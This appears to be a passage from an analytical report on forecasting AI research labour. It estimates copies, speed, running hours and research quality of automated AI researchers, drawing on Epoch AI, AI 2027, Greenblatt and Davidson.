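
Raw operations are also not the best measure for agents, because chips spend time waiting for memory. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6x in a year by that index, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6x.

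The trend in inference prices is less clear. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends*, which uses data up to 2025, found that prices fell by 9x to 900x a year, depending on which benchmark score the buyer wanted to match. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a fall of about 5x to 10x a year for a given level of performance. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated a 13x fall over the year.

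If computing power grows 2.6x a year and token prices fall 5x, the number of copies grows 13x a year. If the figures are 4.6x and 13x, it grows 60x. MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of 25x is inside that range, so it has held up well. The top of the range is probably too high, because it counts some improvements twice. A new chip that runs models more cheaply both adds to the capacity of the world's chips and lowers the price of a token. MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation has the same problem to a lesser degree. Prices can also fall because companies accept lower profits, which doesn't let a chip run more copies.

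Price per token leaves out the number of tokens a task takes. A model that costs a tenth as much per token but uses ten times as many tokens saves nothing. Some researchers have therefore measured the cost of a correct answer, which includes all the tokens the model uses to reach it. *The Price of Progress* cites a study in which this cost fell 24.5x a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2x a year on a harder set of competition problems. Research is presumably more like the harder set. At 3.2x a year, even the fastest growth in capacity would give 15x rather than 60x.

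There is much less data on longer work. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* (2026) treats tokens per unit of useful work as the poorly measured variable in forecasts of AI's electricity use. It suggests watching whether future systems can stay within the low millions to low tens of millions of tokens per human workday. This range is a benchmark, not a measurement. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would equal about 6 million people at 3 million tokens a workday, but only about 600,000 at 30 million.

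The 25x a year figure applies to a fixed level of ability, but companies usually move to newer models because they want the best one doing their research. The best model tends to cost about as much per token as the best model of a year before. Aschenbrenner assumed this in 2024, noting that GPT-4 by then cost less than GPT-3 had at its release. If this holds, the number of copies of the newest model grows only as fast as the supply of chips, by perhaps three to five times a year, and more slowly if the newest model also uses more reasoning tokens per task.

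Both growth rates are correct, but they apply to different cases. A laboratory that keeps running the first model able to do a researcher's whole job could have 25 times as many copies of it a year later. A laboratory that always upgrades would have perhaps four times as many copies, and each would be a better researcher. An estimate that uses 25x a year for copies therefore shouldn't also raise the quality term for the same year.

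Laboratories also have to divide their chips between research and customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, so a chip that runs an AI researcher could be earning money from customers instead. The share set aside for researchers is therefore as much a business decision as a technical one. Greenblatt and Lifland's figure of one fifth is a guess at that share.

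### Don't human researchers get better tools too?

The comparison of 25x with 4% is inconsistent because it includes every new chip and gain in efficiency for AI researchers, but only the number of people for human researchers. Humans also get faster computers and better software every year, and now AI assistants. If extra computing power makes AI researchers more valuable because they can analyse more data and run more simulations, it should make human researchers more valuable for the same reason.

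This is a fair criticism of the ratio, but only an implausibly large gain in human productivity would change the conclusion. If better tools doubled every human researcher's output each year, human research effort would grow about 2.1x a year, and AI research effort would still grow 12 times as fast. Nothing on that scale has happened. The technical workers METR surveyed in early 2026 put the total gain in the value of their work from AI at 1.4x to 2x, after several years of AI tools.

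Doubling a laboratory's chips can double its number of AI researchers within days, whereas a human researcher with twice the computing power is still one person with the same hours in the week. Her experiments may run sooner, but the AI researchers' experiments would too.

The objection does expose a problem with the unit. If human researchers get more productive every year, one "human equivalent" stands for more work in 2030 than in 2025, so the same AI output equals fewer people. Greenblatt's January 2023 cutoff for the human's tools solves this too. If the unit is a human researcher with the tools available at that date, the 4% is a fair measure of growth in the number of units, and everything AI adds is counted separately.

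### How the forecasts of 2023 and 2024 have fared

Steinhardt estimated in 2023 that the computing power used to train a leading model in 2030 would be enough to run it for 1.8 million years at human speed, with a middle range of 400,000 to 10 million years. People often quote this as 1.8 million copies working at five times human speed, which is slightly wrong because he forecast an amount of work. At five times human speed, 1.8 million copies would use up that computing power in 2.4 months.

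He began with GPT-3, which took 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train and takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ to generate a token. The same number of operations used in training would generate about 900 billion tokens, or 3,400 years of continuous thought at 500 tokens a minute. He projected that training compute would grow about 33,000-fold by 2030. Part of the increase would go into larger models, which need more operations per token, so the years of thought would grow only with the square root of training compute, or about 180-fold. He then raised the result because GPT-3 was too big for the amount of data it was trained on, and lowered it because training text would run short.

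The chips can sustain fewer copies than the headline figure. If the training run lasts 1.2 years, the same chips can keep 1.5 million copies running at human speed, or 300,000 at five times human speed.

By his own conversion, OpenAI passed that mark years early, in 2025. Its 19 trillion tokens a day equalled the output of about 26 million human-speed copies, each producing 500 tokens a minute around the clock. This happened mainly because models became capable without growing nearly as large as he expected. His method implies a model with around 8 trillion parameters in 2030, while GPT-5 probably used 300 billion or fewer for each token. Epoch AI's median estimate of 7 million workers, which partly accounts for how many tokens real tasks need, is equivalent to 2.3 million human-speed instances, much closer to his forecast for 2030. He therefore overestimated how much compute each token would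 need, but also underestimated how many tokens it would take to get work done.

Aschenbrenner's 2024 figure was far higher. He expected fleets of tens of millions of chips by 2027, measured in A100s, the generation before the H100. His calculation, in a footnote, converts rental prices into tokens:

- An A100 costs about $1 an hour, and a dollar buys about 33,000 tokens from GPT-4 Turbo.
- Tens of millions of chips therefore produce about a trillion tokens an hour.
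- A person thinks 6,000 tokens an hour, so this equals roughly 200 million people.
- Setting aside half the chips for experiments leaves 100 million.

Aschenbrenner's hardware forecast has been fairly accurate so far. According to Epoch AI, the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, and companies other than the top AI laboratories held most of them. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s. Aschenbrenner also thought that the fleets of 2027 could generate around 30 trillion tokens a day, about as much text as the whole public internet contains. Google's models were already processing more than that each day by July 2025, though the total probably includes input as well as generated text.

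The conversion into people has been much less accurate. GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do software work that takes a human an hour. At that rate, half a trillion tokens an hour equals 500,000 to 5 million people, not 100 million. Aschenbrenner did say that the exact numbers mattered little beyond showing that the idea was plausible, and "many millions" still fits the optimistic end of the range. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* made a bolder prediction of a million copies running at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using only 6% of one company's computing power.

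Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, published in October 2026, gives the most useful estimate of how many agents the chips shipped by the end of 2027 could run. It starts from memory, since every running agent needs space on a chip for its record. By this estimate, the chips' memory could hold 33 to 171 million agents running frontier models at the same time, or billions running efficient open models. Aschenbrenner's 100 million is inside the first range. But that range covers every AI chip in the world, and it doesn't account for how much work each session does. A laboratory that owned a tenth of the memory and used a fifth of its share for research could run about 700,000 to 3.4 million agents.

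## How speed and working hours enter the count

Knowing that a laboratory's chips can run a million agents doesn't tell us how much work those agents do in a day. That depends on how fast each one works and for how many hours. "Speed" can mean three different things here:

- **Generation speed** is the number of tokens a model writes per second.
- **Thinking speed** is generation speed divided by an estimate of how fast a person thinks.
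- **Task speed** is the serial speed in the simple product: how many times faster than a person an instance finishes the same work.

Generation speed is easy to measure. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the model-testing company Artificial Analysis reports 45 to 49 tokens a second for the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. It puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at about 62. Generation can be much faster on special hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a limited service that runs an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed.

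Thinking speed is much less certain, because nobody knows how many tokens a human thought is equivalent to. GPT-6 Astra generates 45 tokens a second, which is 27 times as fast as a person if people think at 100 tokens a minute, as Aschenbrenner assumes. It is about five times as fast using Steinhardt's figure of 380 words a minute, and half as fast if people think at 4,200 words a minute.

Task speed avoids this problem, since anyone can time a person and an instance on the same job. It is also the measure we need for counting researchers. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of AI 2027, uses it to define AI researchers that are 30 times as fast as the best human. Under this definition, the AI must finish tasks in one-thirtieth of the time, but it doesn't have to write or think 30 times as fast.

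The choice makes a large difference to the numbers in AI 2027. The paper predicts that a leading company in 2027 will run 200,000 copies at about 400 tokens a second, and counts these as equivalent to 50,000 agents with a task speed of 30. That is the labour of 1.5 million people, or 7.5 per copy. Elsewhere, AI 2027 treats roughly 230 tokens a second as 20 times human thinking speed, which would make each copy equivalent to about 35 people and the whole workforce to 7 million. The gap may arise partly because the lower figure compares the copies with the best researchers, who presumably work faster than most.

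### Why faster tokens don't bring equally fast work

The time a task takes depends partly on how much the model writes. GPT-6 Astra has several effort settings, which control how long it reasons. Artificial Analysis found that the model took 3.1 minutes per test task at the lowest setting and 19.2 minutes at the highest, although it generated tokens at almost the same speed. At the highest setting it wrote about five times as many tokens and scored much better.

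A model can also get faster by writing less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulations in which the model took about 40 minutes per computer-use task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra doesn't seem to generate tokens faster than Sol, whose standard speed is roughly 54 tokens a second, based on the Ultrafast figures. But Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra used the fewest tokens of any agent in its coding tests.

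Agents also spend time running programs, searching files and waiting for web pages, and faster token generation doesn't shorten any of that. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) gives results from Cerebras, which makes Ultrafast's chips. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional office work, Ultrafast finished tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard model. If it generated tokens a full 14 times as fast, other activities must have taken about 12% of the original time, or 12 minutes of a 100-minute task. Ultrafast would cut the remaining 88 minutes to about 6, so the task would take about 18 minutes, two thirds of which faster generation can't reduce. Even if generation were instant, tasks would finish less than nine times as fast as with the standard model.

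Each response also begins after a delay. Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the documentation for a faster setting on its Claude models, explains that the setting speeds up text generation but is not aimed at reducing this delay. An agent that calls the model hundreds of times in a task encounters the delay with every call.

Retries are harder to account for. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) describes agents that did what looked like 3 to 12 months of human work on large software projects. They repeatedly wrote tests, ran them and fixed whatever failed. This uses a lot of tokens on failed attempts, but bad decisions rarely ruin the project because the tests expose them. On an AI research task, an agent made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. It chose its ideas poorly and spent a lot of its time waiting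 for runs to finish.

Published results rarely compare how long an agent and a person take on the same work, so speed ratios for long tasks are mostly guesses. If each of these runs lasted two weeks, the agent would have been 6 to 26 times as fast as one person on the software projects, but slower than a person on the research task. The same model can therefore work at very different speeds on different tasks in the same month. A count of researchers should use the speed on research, including any parts where the agent is slow.

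### The running-hours factor

The running-hours factor of 4.4 compares an instance that never stops with a person who works 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours. For a researcher who works 60 hours a week, or 3,000 hours a year, the factor is 2.9. The same AI work therefore equals more researchers on normal hours than on long hours, so anyone making an estimate should state which hours they assume and use them throughout.

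The working-hours factor overstates the gain when the work depends on experiments, because human researchers' experiments already run at night. OpenAI says its researchers commonly launch a batch of experiments overnight and review the results in the morning. The chips don't usually stand idle between one team's experiments either. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that the chips run another team's experiments while the first team writes code.

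Suppose an experiment takes four hours and its results take almost no time to read. A person who starts runs at 9 a.m., 1 p.m. and 5 p.m. gets three results each weekday, or 15 a week. The last run ends at 9 p.m., and the person reads its results the next workday. An AI instance that starts each run as soon as the previous one ends gets 42 results a week. It works 4.2 times as many hours as the person but gets only 2.8 times as many results, and it needs 2.8 times as much experiment compute. If each run took a week, working nights would hardly help.

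Some night hours are still useful. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that even medium-sized experiments at leading companies commonly run overnight with nobody watching. An agent could notice at 2 a.m. that a run had failed, fix the bug and restart it, saving most of a night.

Agents also spend time waiting. One that asks a person a question at 6 p.m. may wait until 9 the next morning, and people already account for most of the delays in Claude sessions. Chip capacity can also run short, so when a customer exceeds the limit for Anthropic's fast setting, the service refuses the request and specifies when to retry. If an instance does useful work for only 60% of the year, the factor falls from 4.4 to 2.6. If it needs a human decision every hour, the factor is close to 1, because the instance stops soon after the staff go home. Human researchers also spend part of their 2,000 hours waiting, so a fair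 comparison subtracts waiting time from both or from neither.

Whether the laboratory's total labour needs a discount for stalls depends on the method used to count copies. A waiting instance generates no tokens, so the chips can work for another instance. If the count is based on how many tokens the chips can produce, as Epoch AI's is, stalls delay individual projects without reducing the total, provided the other instances have useful work to do. A count based on open sessions does need a discount for the time instances spend waiting.

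### Counting the nights twice

It is easy to multiply by the running-hours factor when the speed already includes it. In the AI Futures Project post, for example, the speed of 50 for each of the imaginary company's 200,000 AI researchers includes a factor of 3 for working day and night. Greenblatt gives the full breakdown in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you*:

| Source of speed | Factor |
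|---|---|
| Working all hours without getting tired | 3 |
| Direct speed | 5 |
| Better coordination | 2 |
| Varying the computing power used, or handing work to a cheaper, faster model | 2 |
| Product | 60 |

He rounds the 60 down to 50, partly because he worries that he is overestimating. The company's total of 10 million human equivalents therefore already counts the nights. Anyone who multiplies by 3 again gets 30 million, and anyone who uses 4.4 gets 44 million. To show the hours separately, the calculation should first divide them out of the speed, which leaves a speed of about 17 per hour worked:

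200,000 × 17 × 3 ≈ 10 million

A factor of 3 corresponds to a human working week of about 56 hours. Only the 5 in the table resembles generation speed. The 2 for coordination could cause double counting if an estimate used the 50 and then added a separate bonus for how well the copies work together.

AI 2027's speed factor of 30 is as ambiguous as the one in Forethought's scenario. For a task that takes a person a week, it could mean 80 minutes, which is a thirtieth of 40 working hours, or 5.6 hours, which is a thirtieth of seven full days. The running-hours factor applies only to the first reading. If an estimate doesn't make clear that its speed is per hour worked, leaving the running-hours factor at 1 is safer.

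### Many slow copies or fewer fast ones

The same chips can run many slow instances or fewer fast ones. With batching, a chip reads the model's weights from memory once and uses them to produce one token for each of many sessions, so it spends less time per token fetching weights. But the chip must also read each session's stored text, so adding sessions makes every session wait longer for its next token.

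AI 2027 works through an example with an imaginary 2027 chip that has 17.8 terabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 720 terabytes a second, which is the rate at which it can read that memory. The model has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes. After a small reserve, 11 terabytes remain for session data, enough for 440 sessions of 20,000 tokens each. To generate one token for every session, the chip has to read all 16 terabytes of parameters and session data. It can do this 720 ÷ 16, or 45, times a second, so each session gets 45 tokens a second.

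To run the model faster, the company can split it across ten chips that all read at once, and serve only ten sessions. The group then reads 5.3 terabytes per round at 7,200 terabytes a second, so each session gets about 1,350 tokens a second. The table compares these two extremes with the deployment that AI 2027 forecasts for early 2027, all scaled to 1,000 chips.

| Arrangement | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
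|---|---|---|---|
| As many copies as fit | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| Forecast for early 2027 | 75,000 | 230 | 17.3 million |
| As fast as possible | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

From the first row to the second, each copy becomes five times as fast and total output falls by only 13%. From the second to the third, speed rises another sixfold, but output falls by 92% because the chips spend nearly all their time reading the weights, and each reading serves only ten sessions. The calculation doesn't fully account for delays in communication between chips, so high speeds probably reduce output even more than this. An estimate that combined the number of copies in the first row with the speed in the third would overstate the labour 30-fold.

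Prices in 2026 give a rough idea of the trade-off between speed and number of copies. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price per token, and OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers the same for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the full 2.5 times, a fast instance costs five times as much per hour as a standard one. The budget for 1,000 standard instances therefore pays for 200 fast ones, which together write half as many tokens.

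Speed used to cost more. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, the first fast mode, for Claude Opus 4.6, cost up to six times the standard price for the same 2.5-fold gain. At that price, the budget would have paid for only 67 fast instances. Prices also reflect profit and demand, so they are an imperfect guide to what a laboratory gives up by using its own chips.

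On ordinary AI chips, memory bandwidth is the main limit on the speed of a large model, as Er explains. Adding chips helps only up to a point, because each token depends on the ones before it, so the model can't write different parts of its reasoning at the same time. Spreading the model over more chips also means more time passing data between them. Cerebras partly gets around these limits by making a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of very fast memory on the chip. By AI 2027's figures, it reads memory about 5,800 times as fast as an H100 but holds only half as much, and it costs $2–3 million, compared with $40,000 for an H100. Storing the 10-trillion-parameter model alone would take 114 of these chips, costing roughly $230–340 million.

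Very fast AI researchers will therefore probably be a small part of the workforce at first. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast that a company in 2027 might run a small group of them at up to about 2,000 tokens a second on specialised chips. Ultrafast had reached 750 tokens a second by August 2026, though only for selected customers.

### More rounds of learning in a year

A laboratory might still give up a lot of total output for speed, because a fast researcher can learn from more results in a year. Suppose each round of a project takes 40 hours of thinking and coding, followed by an experiment that runs for 24 hours over the weekend. A person completes about 50 rounds a year. An instance that works around the clock and thinks and codes 30 times as fast needs 80 minutes plus the 24 hours for the experiment, so it completes about 346 rounds a year.

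Thirty copies working at human speed and hours could try 30 ideas in every round, but they would still complete only 50 rounds a year. If the idea for round 200 depends on the result of round 199, they would need four years to reach it, while the fast instance would need seven months. How many extra copies it takes to make up for lower speed depends on the parallel exponent, λ.

The advantage shrinks as experiments get longer. With one-hour experiments, the fast instance could complete more than 3,700 rounds a year, but with month-long experiments it would complete only about 12. OpenAI says that Ultrafast already lets its researchers replace their overnight routine with several rounds within a working day. This presumably works best when the experiments consist of running the model, since a faster model doesn't shorten a training run on other chips.

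Long stretches of work are also more valuable than the same hours in small pieces. The AI Futures Project post says that a person can do more than 50 times as much in a year as in a week, because starting a new project and switching between projects both take time. Fifty years of uninterrupted work might be worth more than 50 separate years for the same reason, although the post expects a smaller difference there. Greenblatt describes 20,000 instances at 50 times human speed as a million researchers who can combine, 50 at a time, into one person who thinks 50 times as fast. A million ordinary researchers could work the same number of hours in a year, but none of them could spend 50 years' worth of work on one problem in that time.

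## How far an AI researcher can stand above the best human scientists

The last term in the simple product is quality. Human scientists give a first idea of how much it can vary, because a few produce far more than the rest. In *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, Alfred Lotka (1926) counted chemists' papers in part of a ten-year index and physicists' entries in a set of historical tables. In both fields, the number of people with n contributions was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 people with one contribution, about 25 had two, 11 had three and one had ten. Under this rule, 61% of people make a single contribution and about 6% make ten or more.

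William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, proposed an explanation in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957). Publication rates in the laboratories he studied roughly followed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve. We would expect this if the effects of different skills multiply rather than add. Shockley thought that to publish a paper, a scientist has to find a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write it up, write well enough, make use of criticism, submit the paper and persist through revisions. Someone 50% better than a colleague at all eight would publish about 25 times as much (1.5⁸).

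By the same arithmetic, one weak skill can offset much of an AI's advantage in the others. If an AI were 50% better than the best human at seven of the eight skills but only a tenth as good at recognising a worthwhile result, it would be 1.7 times as productive.

### Ability, luck and staff

A company that copies a researcher gets her skill, but not her luck, reputation or assistants. The quality term should leave out those last three, but publication records reflect all four.

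Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact*, tried to separate out luck. They found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be any paper of her career, from the first to the last. In their model, a paper's impact is a random draw multiplied by a personal factor, Q, which stays constant. Scientists who publish more get more draws, so they are more likely to have a great success even if their Q is ordinary. Q includes anything that stays constant over a career, such as a job at a rich university, so it doesn't measure ability alone.

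Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022), in *Labor Advantages Drive the Greater Productivity of Faculty at Elite Universities*, found that professors at prestigious American universities publish more mainly because they have more funded students and junior researchers working with them. Early success also brings more funding. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding*, compared applicants who scored just above and just below the cut-off for a Dutch early-career grant. The winners received more than twice as much funding over the next eight years, though reviewers had rated the two groups almost identically.

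Fame seems to matter less once a paper has been published. In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014) studied papers that scientists had published before winning a prestigious appointment. The appointment raised citations to those papers only slightly and briefly.

Pay is an even worse guide to ability. According to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), star researchers at leading AI companies earn over ten times as much as most of their colleagues, and perhaps over 100 times as much as an average postdoc. Small differences in ability can produce pay gaps this large when one person's work reaches a huge market and hiring more people doesn't make up for lower quality, as is the case in AI research. Stars also earn more because they manage teams and know their employers' trade secrets. Shockley, by contrast, found that pay in his laboratories rose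 much more slowly than output.

Epoch AI illustrates the second condition with a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher gets insights from two of them, and a star gets insights from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they get the same two insights. The star is only 1.5 times as good, but the company has no other way to get the third insight.

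This suggests that the gap in raw output between the best scientists and ordinary ones overstates the gap in ability. The quality term, though, depends on how much more one researcher would achieve than another with the same staff and equipment. A 25-fold difference in that achievement counts in full, even if it comes from eight small advantages.

### Repeating the gap between the median and the best

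No one has measured a researcher better than the best human, so every estimate above that level extends a scale from within the human range. AI 2027 does this with four milestones, which Kokotajlo and Lifland define as follows:

- A superhuman coder does the coding part of AI research as well as a company's best coder.
- A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the company's best researcher.
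- A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the company's best researcher.
- An artificial superintelligence is vastly better than the best human professional at every cognitive task.

At the first three milestones, the company can run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best human. A superintelligent AI researcher therefore differs from a superhuman one only in quality.

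"Vastly better" has a specific meaning here. The gap between the best human and the superintelligent AI researcher is twice the gap between the company's median researcher and its best. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure gaps in logarithms, so doubling a gap means squaring a ratio. If the best researcher is T times as good as the median one:

**superintelligent AI researcher = T² × best human = T³ × median human**

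If the best human researcher is 4 times as good as the median, the superintelligent AI researcher is 16 times as good as the best human and 64 times as good as the median.

"Four times as good" means different things for different skills. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to AI 2027's forecasting models, focuses on research taste, measured by the value a researcher gets from each experiment she selects. Someone with four times the median taste learns as much from one experiment as the median researcher does from four. The model has used a ratio of 3.7 between the taste of the best researcher and that of the median researcher.

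Kokotajlo and Lifland got their own ratios from a survey of eight friends who were current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as the best person there than if everyone were as good as the median person. The median answer was 6.25 times, or 3.25 times for research taste alone. Before seeing the answers, Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4.

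| Basis of the ratio | Best ÷ median | Superintelligent AI researcher ÷ best human |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, research taste only | 3.25 | 11 |
| AI Futures Model, research taste | 3.7 | 14 |
| Worked example | 4 | 16 |
| Survey, all research skills | 6.25 | 39 |
| Research taste, with the median taken over the whole field | 10 to 33 | about 100 to 1,000 |

The last row uses Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess that the median researcher at a leading AI company has at least 3 times, and possibly 10 times, the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. The milestone's definition excludes this row because it refers to the company's own staff, but the table shows how much the answer depends on which median is used. If a company hired only excellent people, the gap between its median and best researchers would be small, so "superintelligent" would be an easy standard to meet there.

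The survey also doesn't quite match the definition. The milestone concerns the value of a researcher's labour before any limits on experiments, but the survey was about the speed of research, which depends on experiments too. If speed grows only with the square root of labour, a company needs 39 times as much labour to go 6.25 times as fast, so the ratio of 6.25 would be much too low. The respondents may also have been thinking of their most famous colleagues, whose reputations partly reflect luck and large teams, and this would make the ratio too high.

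Squaring the ratio assumes that ability keeps paying off at the same rate above the best human as it does below. There is a little evidence that it does so up to the top of the human range. A survey of 12 people for the AI Futures Model implied that each standard deviation of ability improves taste by about the same factor between the 90th percentile and the best researcher as it does between the median and the best. (A standard deviation is the usual unit of spread in a bell curve, and about two thirds of people are within one of the average.)

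Above that range, Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on a thought experiment. If there were a thousand or a million Earths, the best researcher across all of them would surely be better than the best on ours, perhaps by about 10 times. Human minds are also a small part of the range of possible minds, so the limit could be much higher. They think AI could eventually be at least 1,000 times better than the best humans at selecting experiments, but they call this reasoning highly speculative. They are confident only that the limit is probably not exactly at the level of the best person anyone has met.

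The returns could even increase above the human range. The first researcher to surpass everyone else can easily find ideas that nobody before it could have found, and it has no competition for them. The returns could also diminish quickly, for instance if the best humans already choose experiments nearly as well as the available information allows.

AI may already be part of the way up this scale. Lifland and colleagues kept the model runs that fit METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic. In those runs, AI in September 2026 typically has the research taste of a company's median researcher. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured the best model at 2.3 times an expert baseline in experimental taste. If Lifland and colleagues' result is right, AI in September 2026 was one gap below the best human and three gaps below the superintelligent AI researcher.

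### Ranking AI against people on other Earths

Ryan Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research uses ranks instead. Moving from the 1,000th best software engineer in the world to the 100th best is a tenfold improvement in rank, and so is moving from 10th to first. A further tenfold improvement would take an engineer from the best on Earth to the best among the engineers of ten Earths.

Greenblatt's estimate concerns effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. He guesses that once AI can fully automate AI research, each tenfold gain in effective compute from better software could provide all of the following at once:

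- 3 times as many copies
- 1.25 times the speed
- a 20-fold improvement in rank

He starts from full automation, when he expects 20,000 instances, each running at 50 times human speed and about as good as the 10th best human AI researcher. The table applies his three factors without rounding.

| Gain in effective compute | Copies | Speed | Labour in human-speed researchers | Rank in AI research |
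|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 50 | 1 million | 10th best on Earth |
| 10x | 60,000 | 63 | 3.8 million | best on 2 Earths |
| 1,000x | 540,000 | 98 | 53 million | best on 800 Earths |
| 1,000,000x | 14.6 million | 191 | 2.8 billion | best on 6.4 million Earths |

Greenblatt rounds the last row up to 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, or 4 billion researchers. He expects something like that millionfold gain in the first year after full automation if the company goes as fast as it can. In other research fields, the AIs would start at about 100th best, so they would finish a factor of ten lower in rank.

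Greenblatt thinks a laboratory could choose this combination, but it could also run fewer copies of higher quality. The fourth column leaves out quality, so its figure of 2.8 billion researchers at human speed includes no adjustment for their being the best on millions of Earths.

To turn a rank into a multiple of the best human's output, we need to know how many ranks separate the median researcher from the best. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that the median technical employee at a leading AI company is about the 1,000th best in the world, so the gap between the median and the best is a factor of 1,000 in rank. The superintelligent AI researcher, two such gaps above the best human, would be the best on a million Earths. The AIs in the last row of the table would be slightly better, at about 2.3 gaps. If each gap multiplies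 taste by 4, their taste would be about 23 times the best human's.

The figure of 1,000th is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. Elsewhere in his post, Greenblatt imagines a field of 2 million people in which a company's median employee is 1.5 standard deviations above the field's median and its best few people are 4.5 above, or roughly 130,000th and 7th in the field. These ranks differ by more than four powers of ten, and with that gap the same AIs would have only about 9 times the best human's taste.

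Greenblatt suspects that ranks understate progress above the human range, and he prefers to count in standard deviations. He guesses that each tenfold gain in effective compute adds 1.2 standard deviations, so a millionfold gain adds 7.2. The AIs start slightly below the best human and finish about 6 standard deviations above that person. In a field of 2 million, the best person is about 5 standard deviations above the median, so the AIs would be about 11 above the median.

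The two scales agree fairly well within the human range but diverge beyond it. On a bell curve, someone 6 standard deviations above the median is the best across about 500 Earths, and someone 7 above is the best across 400,000. Someone 11 above would be the best across more than 10²¹ Earths, compared with 6.4 million on the rank scale. Greenblatt doesn't mean this literally, because human variation probably doesn't extend past 7 to 9 standard deviations. He uses the board game Go to argue for the steeper scale. He thinks the best Go program that anyone could now build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and that perhaps no number of Earths would produce a human who could compete with it.

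His 1.2 comes from several rough comparisons:

- GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 on human exams such as the LSAT and the GRE, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute.
- Each of OpenAI's early reasoning models (o1-preview, o1 and o3) did about one standard deviation better than the one before on programming and mathematics competitions. OpenAI said that o3 used 10 times as much compute as o1.
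- The training curve of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, suggests 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold gain.
- The correlation between brain size and IQ in people suggests 2 to 6.

None of these comparisons involves research. The exam scores also measure the spread among everyone who takes the exam, but the estimate requires the spread within a profession. Greenblatt acknowledges this mismatch and describes the post as more speculative than his usual work. The factors for copies and speed have even less support, since he presents them as one plausible choice without deriving them.

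He also suggests a method that doesn't use compute. Suppose AI takes two years to go from the level of a company's median employee to the level of its best few, and that the first year after full automation brings five years' worth of progress at the old rate. AI would then advance by 2.5 more gaps of that size, which at a ratio of 4 per gap would make it 32 times as good. If AI had already been speeding up research during the first climb, so that the climb took the equivalent of three years at the old rate, the same five years' worth of progress would bring only 1.7 gaps and a factor of 10. This seems the most promising of the methods, because someone could measure how long the first climb took before relying on the estimate of later progress, though AI had not yet completed that climb in late 2026.

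An AI's position on one of these scales doesn't determine how useful it is. In some fields, being 6 standard deviations better than the best human may hardly help. Greenblatt thinks AI research probably isn't one of these fields, because the best researchers seem to get much more out of the same experiments than median researchers do. He is unsure how far this pattern continues beyond the human range.

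### Turning quality into copies

Many models of AI progress have only one variable for research labour, so they must represent better researchers as more researchers. Davidson and Houlden count AI software as twice as good when the same chips can run twice as many copies. An improvement in quality also counts as a doubling if it speeds up research as much as doubling the copies would.

Tom Davidson has explained the conversion with an example, which goes in steps:

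1. Take a modest improvement in ability within the human range, such as one standard deviation.
2. Find how many more researchers of the old ability would speed up research by the same amount. In the example, tripling their number makes research 1.5 times as fast, and so does one standard deviation of ability.
3. Assume that every further standard deviation does the same, and multiply.

Six standard deviations then make research 1.5⁶, or about 11, times as fast and count as 3⁶, or 729, times as many researchers.

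Davidson doesn't think that 729 average researchers could replace one genius, and he accepts that perhaps no number of them could. His model makes a second unrealistic assumption, that adding copies keeps helping at the same rate however many there already are. He hopes the two errors roughly cancel. The number of copies is then only an intermediate step, and the result is sound if each further improvement in ability keeps speeding up research by the same factor.

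An advantage in research quality becomes a much larger figure when converted into an equivalent number of researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that a researcher who selects experiments 16 times as valuable makes research go 16 times as fast, whatever happens in the rest of the process. At the exchange rate in Davidson's example, matching that speed by adding researchers alone would take about 1,800 times as many top researchers. Under Davidson and Houlden's main assumptions, adding researchers helps less, and 30 times as many make software progress only 2.8 times as fast. At that rate, matching the speed would take about 10,000 times as many.

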